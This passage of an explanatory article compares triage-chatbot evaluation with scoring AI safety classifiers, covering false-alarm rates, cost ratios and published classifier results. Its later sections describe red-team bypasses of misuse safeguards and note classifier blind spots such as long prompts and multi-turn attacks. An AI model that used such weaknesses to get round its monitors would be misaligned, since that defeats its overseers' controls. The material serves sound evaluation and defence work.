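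OpenAI disagreed. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In Medical Economics, the company explained that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access at the time. (The 40 million daily users whom Mount Sinai mentions are therefore probably people who ask ChatGPT about health in general.)

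#### A retest on newer models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They left out the 16 variations and instead changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

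| Wording | Form of answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The models were given the same clinical facts each time, yet the measured rate of under-triage varied threefold. Two language models scored the free-text answers by converting each into one of the four levels. Every free-text miss was advice that these two scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". None of the four levels fits the advice typically given in the cases without test results, which was to be seen the *same day*, and to go to the emergency room if a home test was abnormal or symptoms got worse.

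The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, three models each chose the emergency room in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when they could answer freely. Researchers therefore can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The reference standard is also in doubt. A clinician who audited some of the answers didn't think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. This is one clinician's opinion against the agreed view of three physicians, but it matters because asthma produced most of the misses in the original study. If same-day care is acceptable for that patient, many of the misses behind the 52% figure were not errors.

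The retest weakens the headline figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models of other products, not ChatGPT Health. It also doesn't confirm OpenAI's argument that conversation would fix the errors. About 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and no patient was there to reply. Advice such as "go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" relies on the patient to do the re-check. It works if the patient has a meter, uses it and acts on the result, and the study by Bean and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people will manage every step.

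Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a multi-turn test in which researchers script the patient's replies. This would show whether a chatbot asks the question that reveals the emergency, but not whether a frightened person would answer accurately.

OpenAI has since changed the product. In June, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to US users in July. Neither the original study nor the retest covers that version.

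## When boundary scoring suits AI safety classifiers

A chatbot that tells patients where to seek care does much the same job as a triage nurse. A safety classifier's job is different because it screens conversations on any topic, nearly all of them harmless. How well the 2/3 boundary works as a model for scoring a safety classifier depends on which danger it is meant to detect.

One danger is that a user may be in a suicidal crisis, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct such users to helplines. In September 2025 the company also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it considered more consistent at applying safety guidelines, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

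Someone may also ask a model for help with serious misuse, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cyberattack classifiers. A *probe*, a very small model that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests.

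Many safety classifiers output only yes or no. With two categories, exact accuracy and two-way accuracy are the same, because there are no harmless confusions between levels to ignore. The triage practice of reporting misses and false alarms separately still applies.

### The argument for transfer

The case for scoring a safety classifier like the 2/3 boundary depends on five conditions:

1. A definite action follows when a conversation crosses the boundary.
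2. Experts can label the cases near it.
3. Someone can state the cost ratio, at least roughly.
4. The test cases resemble those in use.
5. Someone can correct errors afterwards.

If no definite action follows from the classifier's output, it isn't clear how much harm a miss does. If the labels or test cases are poor, the evaluator gets the number of misses wrong. Evaluators need the cost ratio to choose between classifiers that make different mixes of errors, and later correction affects how much harm each error does. The main triage studies state no cost ratio, so triage doesn't meet every condition either. A safety classifier could therefore fail one condition and still be worth scoring at the decisive threshold.

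### A million conversations

The main difference between safety classifiers and triage is how rare the dangerous cases are. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate (99% specificity) screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous.

1. It catches 90 of the dangerous conversations and misses 10.
2. It raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999.
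3. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are right, or fewer than one in 100.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 12 would be right. The table adds a classifier that flags nothing and one that misses half of the dangerous conversations:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (flags nothing) | 0% | 100 | 0 | 99.990% |
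| 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 98.999% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 99.899% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 99.895% |

As in triage, flagging nothing gives the highest accuracy. Accuracy also barely distinguishes the last two, because 40 extra misses change it by only 0.004 percentage points.

Two other common measures have similar problems. F1 combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of alarms that are right, so it depends on the proportion of dangerous cases the evaluator puts in the test. The classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test in which half the conversations were dangerous, and 0.02 on the million conversations. The AUROC averages sensitivity over all false-alarm rates, most of which are far too high to use. A classifier that caught 20% of dangerous conversations at any false-alarm rate below 2%, and all of them above it, would have an AUROC of about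 0.98, but at a rate of 0.1% it would miss 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations.

Sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids these problems. If two classifiers raise the same number of false alarms, the one with fewer misses is better, however misses are weighted against false alarms. The false-alarm rate also largely determines the workload. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to review the alarms at a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 90 hours at 0.1%.

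A false-alarm rate is also fairly easy to measure. Almost every conversation is harmless, so the share of ordinary traffic that a classifier flags is a close upper estimate and requires no labeling. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because an evaluator would have to find the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

The right false-alarm rate still depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Measured by net benefit, using the classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. At a 0.1% rate, a miss needs to be only 11 times as bad.

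### What developers publish

Developers mostly publish how common suicidal crises are and how well their models reply to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is 500 messages in a million, five times the prevalence in the example. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly a third of a classifier's alarms would be correct.

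The 0.05% is uncertain because OpenAI has to detect such messages to count them. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce that figure even if no user were at risk. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall (also called sensitivity), but it gives no figure for either.

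Its main scores rate the model's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated evaluation found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. A model can give a good reply without any classifier flagging the conversation, so these scores don't measure boundary sensitivity.

Developers publish more about misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the design Anthropic still builds on, reports that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

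*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed false-alarm method to test newer versions that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first set each classifier's cut-off so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the classifiers resisted attack. On a month of real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries.

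Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The improvement is smaller compared with the last-generation system in the same study, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of a cut-off. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the cut-off that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 5 on the miss rate and 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts. (Harmless questions about security had a weight of 2, but there were none in the data they used to set the cut-off.)

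Those weights apply to rates, not to individual errors, and make a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate ten times as bad as the same rise in the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the rise in the false-alarm rate affects 9,999 times as many prompts, so the weights imply that one miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, which implies a ratio of about 200, but raised the weight because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they selected, the change cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. In the million conversations, that would avoid about eight misses and add about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each miss avoided. Having both sets of results is useful because readers can see the tradeoff. But the researchers chose the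 weight by looking at the error rates, not by working out how much harm a cyberattack or a needless block does.

### The action at the boundary

Misuse classifiers fit the condition of a definite action well. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user doesn't get that model's answer. A weaker model usually replies instead, so the action is fairly mild and a developer can accept more false alarms. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is up to 100 times the 0.05% of queries flagged by the system that refuses outright, although sessions aren't the same as queries and Fable 5's safeguards cover more topics.

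Some systems respond in steps of increasing severity. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so of a million queries, about 55,000 would get a closer look and 500 a refusal. The relative harm of false alarms and misses differs at each step, since an unnecessary second look uses a little computing and an unnecessary refusal denies the user an answer. An evaluator should therefore score each step separately. A high false-alarm rate is fine at the first step, but a miss there is final because the second classifier never receives the conversation.

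For a suicidal crisis, the action is often less definite. ChatGPT might show a helpline, switch models or respond with more care, and the cut-off should depend on the action. If missing a crisis is 99 times as bad as showing a helpline unnecessarily, the helpline should appear once the estimated risk reaches 1%. Alerting a relative by mistake could seriously harm the user's privacy, and if a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 20%. A single sensitivity for "crisis detection" would be hard to interpret without knowing which action it referred to.

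Boundary scoring suits crisis detection best when the classifier triggers something separate from the model's reply, such as a helpline message. If the classifier only changes the reply slightly, it makes more sense to score the reply.

### Labelling cases near the boundary

Experts can probably label an explicit suicide plan quite consistently. Hints of suicidal intent are harder to label, and there is little evidence on how often experts agree about them. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users were in danger.

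A single message may also contain too little information. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages, so the right label may change as the conversation goes on. An evaluator would have to specify how early a flag must come to count as a hit. If the classifier flags the tenth message but an expert would have acted at the third, the conversation could be scored as a hit or a miss depending on that rule. Outcomes also help less than in triage, because a hospital can usually find out what happened to a patient, whereas a developer rarely knows what a user did after closing the chat.

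The timing of a flag also matters for misuse. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a test of its ability to exploit software flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, but only after 27 turns on average. A developer who counts any flag as a success would calculate a sensitivity of 99%, regardless of what the model did before the flag.

The larger difficulty with misuse is that harmless and harmful requests can be identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect people from. An expert can recognise that a request involves growing a pathogen but often can't tell what the person intends.

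Anthropic draws the boundary by subject, and its classifiers are meant to block dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). This makes labelling easier, but it also means that blocking a vaccine researcher's dual-use request counts as a correct alarm. High sensitivity therefore shows that the classifier follows the policy, but it doesn't show how many of the people it stops were dangerous.

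The needless blocks also mainly affect certain professions. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 for routine cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates. The Google probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary coding prompts but on 6.7% of harmless questions about security, so a tool with a low average false-alarm rate can still frustrate security staff.

### Stating the cost ratio

Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis should be able to give a rough range for how many unnecessary helpline messages they would accept to reach one person at risk. The number would probably be large, but it would have a limit because users who keep seeing the message may ignore it or stop confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI's post doesn't include such a ratio.

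The ratio is harder to set for misuse because the worst outcome is extreme and very unlikely. Most people who get past a classifier could never build a weapon, but one who could might kill thousands. The average harm from a miss therefore depends almost entirely on the tiny probability of such an attack, which nobody can measure well. Anthropic justifies blocking nearly all biology requests at launch by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". That is a good reason to choose a high ratio, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

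A reader also can't infer the ratio from a developer's choices with much confidence. The Google weights imply a ratio of about 1,000 if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, but about 100,000 if one in a million is. Nobody knows how common serious misuse is, partly because people who intend harm try to hide it.

Without a ratio, an evaluator can still use boundary scores to compare classifiers at the same false-alarm rate, but the comparison doesn't show the developer what that rate should be. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic gave no miss rate from before or after the update, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting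 more misses.

### Test cases and real use

A classifier can do well on one kind of prompt and fail on another that looks only slightly different. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, but users also submit whole codebases. The results for two probes and a language model acting as a classifier were:

| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
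| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, very long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe had a sensitivity of 86% on short prompts but below 1% on very long ones, so an evaluator who tested only short prompts would have missed the problem. The selected probe mostly fixes this, but its miss rate still triples when an attack develops over several turns. A single miss rate for the whole classifier would need to weight each type of attack by how common it is in real use, which nobody knows.

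Error rates can also be lower in deployment than in testing. The earlier Anthropic systems refused a smaller share of production traffic than of WildChat conversations. A developer can easily correct an estimated false-alarm rate by running the classifier on real traffic before letting it block anyone.

Crisis tests can make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Such a test is useful for tracking progress, just as the written ESI cases are useful for comparing nurses, but it can't be used to estimate how many people in crisis get a poor response.

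Short tests may be too easy. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 without the Claude app's standing instructions responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk, but appropriately in only 58% of longer conversations. With those instructions, the second figure was 96%. Both longer tests were small, with margins of error of 14 and 6 points, and they scored the model's replies rather than a classifier's alarms. But a developer who tested only single messages would have missed the problem.

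### Correcting errors afterwards

A person in crisis often keeps talking, which gives the classifier more chances to detect the danger. If it misses 30% of messages that signal danger and its errors are independent, it will miss three such messages in a row only 2.7% of the time. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a classifier that misreads someone's way of expressing distress will probably misread it again. OpenAI says that when its systems fail to block content they should have blocked, the classifier has usually underestimated the content's severity. If that tendency is consistent, more messages will help less than they would if the errors were independent.

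Human review is less likely to catch these misses. As with KATE, reviewing only the alarms can't find them. If there were 10 misses among a million conversations, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one miss.

Developers can look for misuse after the event by checking for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions this as one defence. It might stop a long project partway through, but the developer can't take back instructions that someone has already read, so this correction is weaker than moving a patient up from triage level 3 to level 2.

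False alarms are easier to correct. The fallback model gives most users some answer immediately. Organisations doing legitimate biomedical or security work can also apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This option helps a vetted laboratory more than a student, but it reduces the average harm from a false alarm and so supports a more cautious cut-off for everyone else.

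### People who adapt to the filter

People who want help with a cyberattack may adapt their requests to get past a classifier, whereas stroke patients don't change their symptoms to avoid being triaged as level 2. They can see when the classifier blocks them, try something else and share what works. A miss rate from a fixed set of test cases therefore understates how often the people who matter most will get through. Even if they learned nothing between attempts, a classifier that catches 99% of independent attempts would let through at least one of 100 attempts about 63% of the time.

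Tests of Fable 5 show the gap. Besides the 407 flags in 410 episodes, an outside tester found that the model complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known ways around the safeguards. But testers from the UK AI Security Institute got answers to individual harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, though they couldn't reliably complete one in that time.

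This objection rules out using the miss rate on a fixed test to estimate the chance of stopping a determined attacker. It applies much less to crisis detection, because most people in distress have little reason to evade a system that offers them a helpline, although some do hide how they feel.

A fixed test doesn't reliably measure how often a safety classifier misses people who are trying to get around it. Going back to overall accuracy wouldn't help, because it comes from the same test and also hides the misses. The false-alarm rate remains valid because ordinary users mostly aren't trying to get around anything. Evaluators need to measure misses differently, and they can do so by holding the false-alarm rate steady and paying skilled people to try to get past the classifier.

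Cunningham and colleagues did this with eight target questions about weapons. They counted a serious bypass when one approach got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's:

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
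| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are very small. At the last-generation rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The payments and questions also changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme found ways to get the two-stage version to answer the whole range of questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The results are stronger evidence that skilled people need a long time to bypass the classifiers than that the final version is nearly four times as safe as the last generation.

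Developers can also make a bypass less harmful by leaving a safety margin. Anthropic describes cyber requests as ranging from clearly harmless to ambiguous to clearly harmful, and it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only those requests. Because the classifier's boundary comes before the point where serious danger begins, an error at that boundary may not let through anything seriously dangerous.

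That distinction mattered within days of Fable 5's launch. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. By Anthropic's account, weaker public models could do everything in the report, so the bypass had crossed only the enforced boundary. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. It didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

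Anthropic has since proposed grading each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. This would give misuse severity levels more like the ESI's, and a developer could report misses by severity. But a company that grades bypasses of its own product has an interest in calling them minor, so the grades would be more credible from testers who don't work for it.
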